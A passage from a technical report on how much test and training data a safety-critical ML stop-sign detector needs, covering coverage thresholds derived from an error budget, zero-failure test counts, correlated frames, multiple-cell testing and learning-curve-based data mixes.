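Their data for relative altitude filled 89.65% of the intervals but had a KL divergence of 1.04, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude. Cramér's V was only 0.17, which they rate as good. The KL failure may be due as much to the target distribution as to the data, since they assumed a broad bell curve but acknowledge that real encounters probably cluster at small altitude differences too.

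The stop-sign example shows how much completeness and representativeness can differ. The table gives both measures for three illustrative datasets, with the real exposures as the target. An empty cell would make the KL divergence infinite, so the calculation gives it a share of one in a million, as Stefani and colleagues do.

| Stop-sign dataset | Cells covered | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
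| In proportion to exposure | 4 of 4 | 0 (excellent) | 0 (excellent) |
| Equal numbers in each cell | 4 of 4 | 0.52 (fail) | 1.54 (fail) |
| In proportion, but with no rainy nights | 3 of 4 | 0.28 (moderate) | 0.18 (good) |

The dataset with no rainy nights does better on both measures than the one with equal numbers, because rainy nights are only 3% of encounters. Stefani and colleagues guard against this by requiring every interval to contain at least one example before they consider the proportions. Only four of the eight inputs they examined, across VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, met both conditions. However, their ratings come from general statistical conventions, and they recognise that a certification argument would need limits based on how relevant each input is to safety.

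*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that measured accuracy depends on the proportions of the test data. In one example, a model correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing because it selects combinations without regard to how often they occur.

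Weighting the results, as described earlier, largely answers this criticism. Both testers would get 90.7% if they weighted cats and dogs by their real shares, though the estimate would be less precise for the animal with few pictures. But weighting cannot make up for cases that are missing from the data, so completeness is a stricter requirement than balance for verification data.

### A completeness threshold from the error budget

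None of these measures determines how much coverage is enough. Stefani and colleagues require 100% coverage of the combinations that their constraints allow. They recognise that this can mean spending effort on improbable conditions, and would let engineers filter those out if the certification authority agreed. Wiesbrock asks for data on every cell with a "non-negligible probability", but does not give a threshold for "negligible". Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the remaining risk after testing is presumably small if coverage is high, but this is true only if the missing combinations are rare and no more harmful than the rest.

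The tolerable error rate provides a way to set the limit. A cautious team can assume that the detector misses every sign in a cell that the verification data lacks. With a miss rate of 1, each uncovered cell contributes its exposure × severity weight to the expected harm. The condition for all of them together is:

the sum, over uncovered cells, of exposure × severity weight ≤ share of the budget reserved for gaps × tolerable error rate

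In the illustrative example, the tolerable rate is 1 in 500, or 0.2%. If every cell has a severity weight of 1 and the team reserves half the budget for gaps, uncovered cells may account for at most 0.1% of encounters. Rainy nights account for 3%, 30 times the limit, so the team cannot leave that cell empty. If a miss on a rainy night does five times as much harm, uncovered conditions within rainy nights may account for at most 0.02% of all encounters.

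The limit applies to all uncovered cells combined. A thousand uncovered cells with 0.001% of encounters each would seem negligible individually, but together they would account for 1%, ten times the limit.

Reserving half the budget is a choice, and a larger reserve leaves less for the misses that the detector makes in covered cells:

| Share of budget reserved for gaps | Most encounters that uncovered cells may hold | Highest miss rate in covered cells |
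|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 1 in 555 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 999 |
| 90% | 0.18% | 1 in 4,991 |

A team with a very good detector but few pictures of rare conditions might prefer a large reserve, while one that can easily collect more pictures would do better with a small reserve.

Assuming that the detector always fails is usually too pessimistic. In Cody and colleagues' experiment, the network misread 19% of the uncovered images at 15 degrees and 91% at 90 degrees, which is no better than guessing. If a team could show that its detector misses at most half the signs in uncovered cells, the limit would double to 0.2% of encounters, but this would require test pictures from those cells, which would then no longer be uncovered. The assumption matters less for gaps in the development data, because testers can measure how well the detector handles conditions missing from its training.

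### How exposure changes the count

Unlike a simple count, the limit weights each cell by how often it occurs. Suppose the same 0.1% applied to Paterson and colleagues' detector, and that heavy rain and dense fog were each present in 1% of encounters. If they occurred independently, they would coincide in 0.01%. The team could leave out all 108 combinations that contain both, 6% of the total, and use only a tenth of the limit. A dataset that lacked only the most ordinary combination, an undamaged and unobstructed sign in normal light and clear weather, would have 99.94% coverage, but that combination might account for more than half of all encounters.

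The assumption of independence needs checking. If a tenth of the encounters in heavy rain also had dense fog, the two would coincide in 0.1% of encounters and use up the whole allowance. Estimating the exposure of each of 1,728 cells separately would take a very large amount of data. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers to specify how common each level is and how the features affect one another (for example, fewer pedestrians are out in the rain), then calculates the probability of every combination.

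A team can also check the total share of encounters in uncovered cells directly. It could take 3,000 random encounters from ordinary driving within the ODD and check whether any belong to an uncovered cell. If none did, the team could be 95% confident that uncovered cells hold no more than 0.1% of encounters. The sample has to include signs that the detector missed, so the team would need people or a separate map to find them. It also has to come from drives that aren't in the dataset, or it would share the dataset's gaps.

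The result still depends on how finely the team divides the conditions, since a dataset can fill four broad cells but lack half-hidden signs. Wiesbrock suggests dividing cells until the model is about equally likely to fail on any example within the same cell. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically and recommends making the cells as fine as practical. A team that reports its coverage should fix the cells before it counts, since merging two of them afterwards could make a gap disappear. If the team never listed a feature, such as flashing lights around a sign, its absence from the data would not appear as a gap.

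An average over all encounters can also hide a higher risk for one group or place. Wiesbrock describes a system that must miss no more than 1 in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the overall rate is about 1 in 100 million, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Similarly, if most of the uncovered stop signs were in one town, the team should apply the limit within that town as well as across the whole ODD.

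### Adding data or narrowing the ODD

If uncovered cells hold too many encounters, the team has to fill some of them or exclude them from the ODD. Suppose the illustrative dataset has gaps for half-hidden signs on rainy nights, which make up 0.12% of encounters, and badly damaged signs on rainy days, which make up 0.05%. The total of 0.17% is over the limit. Filling the larger gap would bring the total down to 0.05%, which is within the limit, but filling only the smaller one would not reduce it enough. If misses on rainy nights are also more harmful, the team has even more reason to start with the larger gap.

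*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) uses missing combinations this way to choose which pictures to collect next. An exposure-weighted list would also show which gaps the team could leave until later.

Collecting real pictures of rare conditions is slow, depends on luck and can be dangerous. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues therefore propose generating synthetic images to fill gaps that the requirements reveal. For the stop-sign team, it might be enough to edit real photos of signs on rainy nights so that parts of the signs are hidden. As with simulator images, the team would still need some real pictures to check the synthetic ones against.

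Narrowing the ODD works only for conditions that the car can detect in time. A car with a clock and a rain sensor could disable self-driving on rainy nights, which would exclude 3% of encounters. It could not disable self-driving only near half-hidden signs, because it would have to detect a sign before it could determine that the sign was hidden. The team would therefore have to exclude all 3% of encounters in order to exclude 0.12%.

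## How many test cases each condition needs

One picture is enough to cover a cell such as stop signs on rainy nights, but a detector that finds the sign in that picture may still miss one in ten such signs. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 500, testers need the detector to find every sign in a set large enough that a worse detector would very probably have missed at least one.

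### A test with no misses

Suppose the illustrative detector misses exactly 1 sign in 500, the limit derived earlier. It finds any given sign with a probability of 0.998, and n signs in a row with a probability of 0.998ⁿ, provided that the encounters are independent. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that this probability is at most 5%. A detector at the limit then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting through without a miss, and a worse one has less. In general:

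n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For 1 in 500, n is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.998), or 1,497. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same answer, 1,500. This shortcut is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. They can apply it to each age group or sex separately, much as testers can apply it to each cell.

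Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the count only to about 2,300. Lowering the limit tenfold has a larger effect, because it requires ten times as many encounters. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

If the detector misses one sign, supporting the same claim takes about 2,370 encounters, and if it misses two, about 3,150. Testers should decide in advance how many misses to allow. If they plan for 1,500 encounters but extend the test to 2,370 after one miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a method that stays valid however often testers look at the results, but it requires somewhat more test cases.

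The test can also reject a good detector. One that misses 1 sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 1,500 signs. Allowing six misses raises that chance of passing to about 62%, but requires about 5,920 encounters. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns learned control policies, also warns that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the true failure rate approaches the limit.

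### Dividing the tests among the cells

A team with 1,500 encounters can divide them among the four cells equally or in proportion to exposure. A third plan, applying the limit of 1 in 500 to every cell, requires 1,500 encounters in each, or 6,000 in total. The table shows the 95% upper confidence limits on the miss rate under each plan if the detector missed nothing.

| Plan | Total encounters | Rainy-night encounters | Upper limit on rainy-night miss rate | Upper limit on overall miss rate |
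|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exposure | 1,500 | 45 | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Equal split | 1,500 | 375 | 0.8% | 0.56% |
| Limit applied in every cell | 6,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Proportional sampling supports the overall limit of 0.2%, but the detector could still be missing 1 sign in 16 on rainy nights. The equal split gives a much tighter limit on the miss rate for rainy nights but a looser one on the overall rate. It tests only 375 signs on clear days, so the miss rate there could be as high as 0.8%, and clear days account for 70% of encounters.

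If a miss on a rainy night does four times the harm, the limit on the miss rate there must be 1 in 2,000 to give equal protection, and the rainy-night cell needs about 5,990 encounters. With the severity weight of five used earlier, it would need about 7,490. Collecting even 5,990 on ordinary drives would mean passing about 200,000 stop signs, which would take the illustrative car about 400,000 miles.

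The team needs far fewer tests if the safety case only has to limit total expected harm. It can then divide the tests in proportion to exposure × severity weight. With a weight of four for rainy nights, the team would test 1,050 signs on clear days, 300 on clear nights, 105 on rainy days and 180 on rainy nights. If the detector misses none of these 1,635 signs, expected harm is within the budget at 95% confidence, whichever cell the undetected weakness is in. However, the miss rate on rainy nights could still be 1.7%, so this plan would not support a separate guarantee for people who drive on rainy nights.

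### Hard cases and exposure weights

AMLAS allows unbalanced verification data so that testers can concentrate on hard cases. Paterson and colleagues recommend "an adversarial mindset". In their road-sign example, they add images from the extremes of each range and images of combinations that trouble human drivers, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light.

To recover the miss rate on the road from such a set, testers weight each cell by its exposure:

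overall miss rate = the sum, over all cells, of exposure × (misses ÷ encounters tested)

Suppose the detector misses one sign on rainy days and three on rainy nights in the equal split. The raw miss rate is 4 in 1,500, or 1 in 375, which exceeds the limit. The weighted estimate is 0.07 × 1/375 + 0.03 × 3/375, or about 1 in 2,300, well within the limit.

This is only a best estimate, though. As the table shows, the equal split could not establish a rate of 1 in 500 even with no misses. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) note that realistic tests should match how often each class of demand occurs, and they provide a way to calculate a confidence bound when they don't.

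Weighting also requires the signs within each cell to be a random sample of that cell. If testers pick the darkest and wettest pictures, they will probably overestimate the miss rate on rainy nights by an unknown amount. One solution is to select pictures with known but unequal probabilities, so that a picture ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) evaluates sampling methods that look for inputs a neural network is likely to get wrong while keeping the estimate of overall accuracy unbiased. With samples of 50 to 800, these methods found more failures than simple random sampling. A team without such a method can keep two test sets, a random one to estimate the rate and a hand-picked one to find weaknesses.

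Mathematical proof can strengthen a test, but the test still needs a large number of signs. Paterson and colleagues suggest using a tool called DeepCert to prove that fog below a certain level would not change the model's classification of any image in the verification set. Such a proof covers many densities of fog for each image, but not signs outside the set.

### Extrapolating to snow and fog

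Exposure weights cannot help with a condition that nobody tested. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, published in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal, Sahu and Carlan (2024) argue that results from a test dataset are hard to extrapolate to everything a system will encounter. They demonstrate this by adding missing conditions to two datasets.

Their stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of signs in a German benchmark and 32.6% after they added artificial snow to the images. Their second model marks the pixels that belong to railway tracks, and its score measures how well the marked areas overlap with the correct ones. The score fell from 57.68% to 43.87% when they added artificial fog. The railway test images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but fog was not one of the labels.

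Sahu and Carlan do not offer a formula for extrapolation. Weighting their figures by exposure gives an overall miss rate of 3.6% if 1% of stop signs appear in snow, and 6.3% if 10% do. But the calculation needs the 32.6% miss rate in artificial snow, which nobody could have worked out from the original test, and real snow may have a different effect.

They also added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, which reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9% of the images that remained. They don't report how many images the monitor rejected. A car still has to stop at a sign when the monitor rejects the image, so a safety case that uses the 7.9% would also need the number of rejections and evidence of what happens after them.

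### Frames, signs and drives

Video frames of one sign are not independent, so 20 of them are worth less than 20 separate signs. Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains for students in the same seminar. Applied to video, it becomes:

effective number of frames = number of frames ÷ (1 + correlation × (frames per sign − 1))

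With 1,500 signs, 20 frames of each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,860 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would be equivalent to only 1,500, one per sign. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients, that measuring more than one member of a group has no benefit if all the members are identical.

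A team that treated all 30,000 frames as independent could claim an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate after a test with no misses. The corrected sample size of 2,860 applies only to misses in single frames. The sample size for a claim about how often the detector misses a whole sign is 1,500 encounters.

Pai faces the same problem with the runway-sign detector. He calculates that testers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. At 12 images per sign, this would take about 2,200 approaches to a sign if the images were independent. Testing the safety objective itself, at most 2 lost warnings in 10,000, would take about 15,000 approaches without a lost warning.

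Pai's figure also depends on a general formula, which he acknowledges is pessimistic. A formula of this kind would require the stop-sign detector to go about 374,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 1,500 under the formula above. The general formula works for any quantity with known limits, but it doesn't use the fact that each test either passes or fails.

Signs may not be independent either, since a hundred signs from one rainy night share the same rain and dirty lens. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this matters for detectors that find cars in laser scans and discard uncertain detections so that few of the accepted ones are wrong. They chose the uncertainty cut-off under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept wrong detections within a limit under another, such as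 rain.

For a limit of 1%, Patel and Jung calculate that a team needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose the cut-off and 368 to test it, because they require more confidence at the second step. The two public datasets they used, nuScenes and KITTI, have 150 and 45 recordings in their validation sets, and only 24 of these show rain in daylight. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite result when they treated frames as independent, but only five did when they counted recordings instead, all at a much looser limit of 10%. Even recordings may be related, since several can come from the same vehicle on the same day.

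The statistical guarantee in Patel and Jung's study limits wrong detections but not missed objects. Where a transferred cut-off met the 1% limit in the frame-by-frame analysis, the detector kept at most 29% of its correct detections. A detector can meet the limit by reporting very few cars, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that combine statistical limits on perception errors with a mathematical model of a vehicle to work out, with high confidence, which states the vehicle could reach. An error limit based on correlated frames would undermine the whole safety calculation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) suggests that such problems could be hard to spot, because researchers who offer safety guarantees often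 don't state their assumptions about perception.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it, and derive cautious limits from tests without failures. The assessor then has to put a number on those doubts, but they appear in the safety case.

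### Testing many cells at once

Testing more cells makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the detector only just breaks the limit in all four cells, each cell has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. This matters if the team plans to use the car only in the cells that pass.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of cells. Patel and Jung ask for this division whenever a safety argument relies on several results at once. With four cells, each gets 1.25%, and the count rises from 1,497 encounters per cell to 2,189. With the 1,728 combinations in Paterson and colleagues' example, each combination would need 5,220 encounters, or about 9 million in total. The correction multiplies the count per combination by only about 3.5, and the rest of the increase comes from the number of combinations.

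A team can skip the correction if it approves the detector only when every cell passes. A detector with one bad cell would have to pass in that cell to be approved, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other cells there are. However, good detectors fail more often under this rule. One that misses 1 sign in 5,000 in every cell has a 74% chance of passing in one cell with 1,500 encounters, but only a 30% chance of passing in all four such cells.

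Showing that a cell is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a detector that found 65% of people in a large set of street images, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If its true detection rate in those conditions were 65% and the cases were independent, the probability of it finding 5 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. Some of the people may have been in the same image, which would weaken the evidence, but the result is still a good reason to investigate. Even if the detector had found all 22, its miss rate in those conditions could still have been as high as 13%.

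Herd and colleagues estimate each condition separately, then weight the estimates by how often each condition occurs. This gave the same overall estimate as simple pooling, 65%, but with about 21 times the measured uncertainty. The pooled figure looked precise because it included thousands of people in common conditions, which masked how little data there was on the rare ones.

### When the count is unaffordable

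If a team cannot collect enough encounters, it can pool cells. Suppose the stop-sign team assumes that the detector misses signs equally often on wet and dry nights. It tests 1,500 random night-time signs, about 196 of them in rain, and sees no misses. The miss rate on rainy nights is then below 0.2% if the assumption is right, but could be as high as 1.5% if it is wrong. The safety case should state the assumption and provide evidence for it, such as similar miss rates in single frames, where misses are common enough to measure with less data. Herd and colleagues found poor results in fog, which shows why it isn't safe to pool cells merely because one of them is small.

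Another option is to add a second channel, such as a laser-based detector. If the two failed independently, each could miss 1 sign in 23 and both would miss the same sign about once in 500. Each detector would then need only about 68 encounters without a miss.

But the detectors' failures may coincide, as with the map and the camera. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that neural networks doing the same visual task sometimes made correlated errors even when their training data, designs and training were separate. If the team assumes nothing about how failures coincide, the two detectors could fail together on as many as 1 sign in 23. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that, in this situation, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system. The team would have to count how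 often both detectors miss the same sign, which again takes 1,500 encounters. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, propose a compromise based on an assessor's confidence that the pair fails together no more often than it would if the failures were independent.

Railway engineers are considering similar combinations. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, expect a single learned component to fall short of most safety-critical requirements, and suggest adding different kinds of detector, checks against maps and monitoring during operation. They report that the safe.trAIn project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for driverless trains. Passing 299 independent demands without a failure would support that figure, so testing it directly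 is feasible.

The team can also exclude rainy nights from operation. This would remove the cell that is most demanding to test, but the car would then depend on its rain sensor. If the sensor overlooked 1 rainy night in 10, the car would meet 0.3% of its signs in an untested condition. Under the cautious assumption that the detector misses all of them, those misses alone would exceed the 0.2% budget. If the team reserves half the budget for such gaps and a miss there does no more harm than elsewhere, the sensor may overlook at most 1 rainy night in 30. Supporting that claim would take about 89 separate rainy nights, with the sensor working on every one, which is much more manageable than testing 1,500 stop signs in the rain.

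## How much of each condition the training data needs

Developers can calculate the number of test signs from the tolerable miss rate, but not the number of training examples, because some models learn from much less data than others. They have to measure how quickly their own model's errors fall as they add examples of each condition.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's path from camera images, using up to 8,192 hours of driving. With the same roads and hazards, a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to become as accurate as a smaller one trained on all 8,192, and 78% less data to match it on lane changes.

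### Learning curves for separate groups

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, fitted a separate curve for each group in a dataset:

error in a group ≈ a × (examples from that group)⁻ᵖ + b × (all examples)⁻ᑫ + floor

The first term is the error that the model can reduce only by learning from the group's own examples, and the second is the error it can reduce by learning from all groups' examples. The floor is the error that remains however much data the developers add. The exponents p and q determine how fast the first and second terms shrink. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples if p is 0.5, but about a thousand times as many if p is 0.1.

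Rolf's team fitted the curves to five datasets, each split into two groups.

| Task | Groups | Fitted p for each group | Examples that reduced the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing pictured move by air or land? | Animals; vehicles | 0.47; 0.54 | Almost only the group's own |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 or over; under 55 | 0.20; 0.13 | The group's own for older patients; everyone's for younger ones |
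| What rating did a book review give? | History; fantasy | 0.07; 0.02 | Everyone's as well as the group's own |
| Did an online student earn a certificate? | Up to secondary education; beyond it | 0.14; 0.07 | Everyone's as well as the group's own |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women; men | 0.02; 0.21 | Everyone's as well as the group's own |

The exponents vary so much that a developer can't reuse a curve from another task. Rolf and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact values, because quite different parameters can fit the same results.

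They found that a model's overall error barely changed across a wide range of mixes, while the errors for each group changed considerably. The overall error rose sharply only at the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures in the first task. Developers who watch only the overall error could therefore choose a mix that is bad for one group without noticing.

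More data can make a model worse. Of the 16,965 skin images available for training, 7,401 came from a single study of only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. The formula cannot represent this because it is based on the assumption that extra examples never do harm.

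Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for why some groups need their own examples. They varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A model that reads chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Accuracy on a group depended more on its share when the pre-trained model already represented that group differently from others. Common explanations, such as a group being rare in the original data or having a high error rate, did not predict how much its share mattered.

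A stop-sign team could use the measured distance between groups to guess whether pictures of dry nights will help on wet ones before collecting any in the rain, but not as proof. Alloula and colleagues show that changing a group's share of the training data can change its accuracy by at most twice that distance, plus any change in overall accuracy. In their simplest experiment, red and green digits were about 0.085 apart, hardly more than random groups, so this limit would still allow a change of 17 percentage points, far more than the stop-sign detector's whole budget of 0.2 points.

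### Extrapolating to 1 miss in 500

Suppose the illustrative detector misses 2% of signs on rainy nights after training on 1,000 rainy-night examples, and 1% after training on 4,000. Four times the data halved the error, so p is 0.5 if there is no floor. Reaching 0.2% means dividing the original error by 10, which takes 10², or 100, times the original data:

1,000 × (2% ÷ 0.2%)² = 100,000 examples

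To photograph that many at 3% exposure, the car would have to pass about 3.3 million stop signs over about 6.7 million miles of ordinary driving.

The same two measurements also fit a curve with p = 0.64 and a floor of 0.3%. If that curve is correct, no number of pictures will bring the miss rate down to 0.2%. The team would have to change the model, the camera or the surrounding software, or exclude rainy nights from the ODD.

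A third measurement may not settle which curve is right. With 16,000 examples, the first curve predicts a miss rate of 0.50% and the second 0.59%. On 10,000 test signs, that is 50 misses against 59, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 64,000 examples, the predictions are 0.25% and 0.42%, which are much easier to tell apart. But by then the team has collected most of the data it was deciding whether to collect.

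Real learning curves have proved hard to extrapolate too. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) considered a model that needed 900,000 labelled photographs to reach 67% accuracy. Four types of curve, fitted to results from up to 600,000 photographs, predicted the model's accuracy to within 1% to 6%, but misjudged the number of photographs needed by 120,000 to 310,000. A learning curve is nearly flat at that point, so a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the predicted number of photographs. When fitted to only a tenth of the data, one type of curve gave an estimate of 4.5 million photographs.

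Most such errors are optimistic. Naumann and colleagues fitted their curves to results from up to 2,048 hours of driving and predicted that 4,793 hours would give the accuracy that actually took 8,192. For turns, they predicted only 2,789 hours. Using all their results, they estimated that reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5% about 273,000. Their fitted curve levels off at 54% of the error measured with 16 hours of data, so on that curve no amount of driving would halve that error.

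They also found that the error developers usually measure can keep falling after safety has stopped improving. When their models drove a simulated car on a highway, the average distance before it left the road increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km. With more data, the predicted paths still got closer to those of human drivers. A stop-sign team that plots errors in single frames should therefore also check that signs missed entirely are becoming rarer.

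Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each, because the curves are uncertain. They also aim slightly above the target, by a margin worked out on an earlier task. In their simulations, this usually meant collecting one to two times the minimum needed.

### The mix that minimises expected harm

A team that can afford only a fixed number of pictures has to decide how to divide them among the cells. Assume that each cell's miss rate follows a curve with the same exponent p and no floor, and that pictures from one cell don't help in another. The expected harm from a cell is then proportional to:

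exposure × severity weight × difficulty × (examples)⁻ᵖ

Difficulty is how high the cell's miss rate is, relative to other cells, when each has the same number of examples. One more picture reduces the harm from its cell by an amount proportional to exposure × severity weight × difficulty × (examples)⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾. In the best mix, that reduction must be equal in every cell, because otherwise the team could reduce total harm by swapping a picture from one cell for a picture from another. Solving for the number of examples gives:

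examples in a cell ∝ (exposure × severity weight × difficulty)^(1/(1 + p))

Rolf and colleagues derive this result without the severity weight, which multiplies the exposure. Their version also accounts for what a model learns from all the examples together, but this does not change the best mix because the total number of examples is fixed.

For the stop-sign detector, assume that p is 0.5, that every cell is equally difficult, and that a miss on a rainy night does four times as much harm as a miss in any other condition. Rainy nights then get about 31% as many pictures as clear days, from (0.03 × 4 ÷ 0.70)^(2/3). If they were also twice as difficult, they would get 49%. The table compares this mix with the two usual ones for a total of 100,000 pictures, using the curve without a floor for every cell.

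| Mix | Rainy-night pictures as a share of clear-day pictures | Rainy-night pictures | Miss rate on clear days | Miss rate on rainy nights | Expected harm, relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exposure | 4% | 3,000 | 0.24% | 1.15% | 2.24 times |
| Equal split | 100% | 25,000 | 0.40% | 0.40% | 2.18 times |
| Minimum expected harm | 31% | 15,800 | 0.28% | 0.50% | 1.92 times |

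The best mix reduces harm by 14% compared with proportional sampling and by 12% compared with an equal split. But the harm still exceeds the budget, because the formula only divides a given number of pictures among the conditions. Meeting the budget with this mix would take about 368,000 pictures.

Even then, rainy nights would have a miss rate of about 0.26%. If every encounter must be equally protected under the safety case, the limit for rainy nights is 0.05%, a quarter of the limit for the other cells. Under the formula, a cell can exceed its limit whenever an extra picture would prevent more harm in another cell. To meet every limit, the team has to read the number of pictures for each cell off the curve, which gives 100,000 for each of the three ordinary cells and 1.6 million for rainy nights. Rainy nights would then make up 84% of the training data, compared with 16% in the mix that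 minimises harm.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, uses a different model of learning, which assumes that a learner masters a situation completely the first time it appears and learns nothing about the others. The best mix then depends on the total number of examples. If four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real encounters, the rarest should get none of the examples when there are five, 14% when there are ten, and 24% when there are a hundred. Novikov concludes that when the total is small, developers should leave out rare situations instead of including a few examples of each.

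That advice maximises the share of encounters the learner can handle, which would be dangerous for a detector whose rarest cell is also its most harmful. Multiplying each exposure by its severity weight would partly correct this. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation, which is most of what a neural network does. Still, both calculations give a more even mix than real exposure once there is plenty of data. Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue, without the mathematics, that a training set can represent the road faithfully and still contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare.

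The exact ratio matters less than the formula suggests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes of each of four datasets. Many unbalanced mixes did as well as an equal split, and some did better, on average accuracy across groups, which counts every group equally.

Estimating the ratio from a small sample is also unreliable. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then used the curves to choose which mix in a larger dataset would minimise the higher of the two groups' errors. Across ten different samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Alloula and colleagues also caution against precise recommendations such as 35% women and 65% men. A sensible team would treat 31% as a starting point, train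 on several mixes around it and compare the weighted miss rates.

### Collecting, resampling, weighting and synthesising

Collecting new examples of the cell that needs them is the most dependable way to change the mix. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare driving scenarios worked better than adding random ones. But the gain depends on which attribute is balanced. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the X-rays by procedure or viewing angle raised average accuracy across groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing them by sex or race had little effect.

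Resampling changes the mix of conditions without collecting new data. Developers either repeat examples from rare cells or discard some from common ones. If only 300 of 10,000 pictures show rainy nights, the team could repeat each one about five times and drop some clear-day pictures. However, the 300 pictures may come from only a handful of nights, and repeating them doesn't show the model any other rainy nights.

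Resampling sometimes works well. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) rebalanced the training data after automatically identifying examples that probably belonged to neglected groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two percentage points. That would be a good tradeoff in many applications, but a one-point loss on clear days would be five times the stop-sign detector's permitted miss rate.

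In other experiments, balancing slightly reduced accuracy. Pan and colleagues used composite pictures of land birds and water birds, most of which appeared against their usual backgrounds. When they repeated the rare combinations of bird and background until all four combinations were equally common, accuracy in the worst group fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. When they instead repeated them to reach an unequal mix, calculated from how easily the model could tell birds and backgrounds apart, it rose to 54.1%.

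They report much better results from discarding common pictures, with 83.7% accuracy in the worst group. But they give the average across groups as 77.7%, which cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Other evidence also favours discarding, at least for large networks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that discarding majority examples can achieve low error on the minority when giving minority examples more weight does not. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that repeating or upweighting examples to balance the groups made worst-group accuracy fall dramatically during training on two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of online comments. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise a few heavily emphasised examples instead of learning what they have in common.

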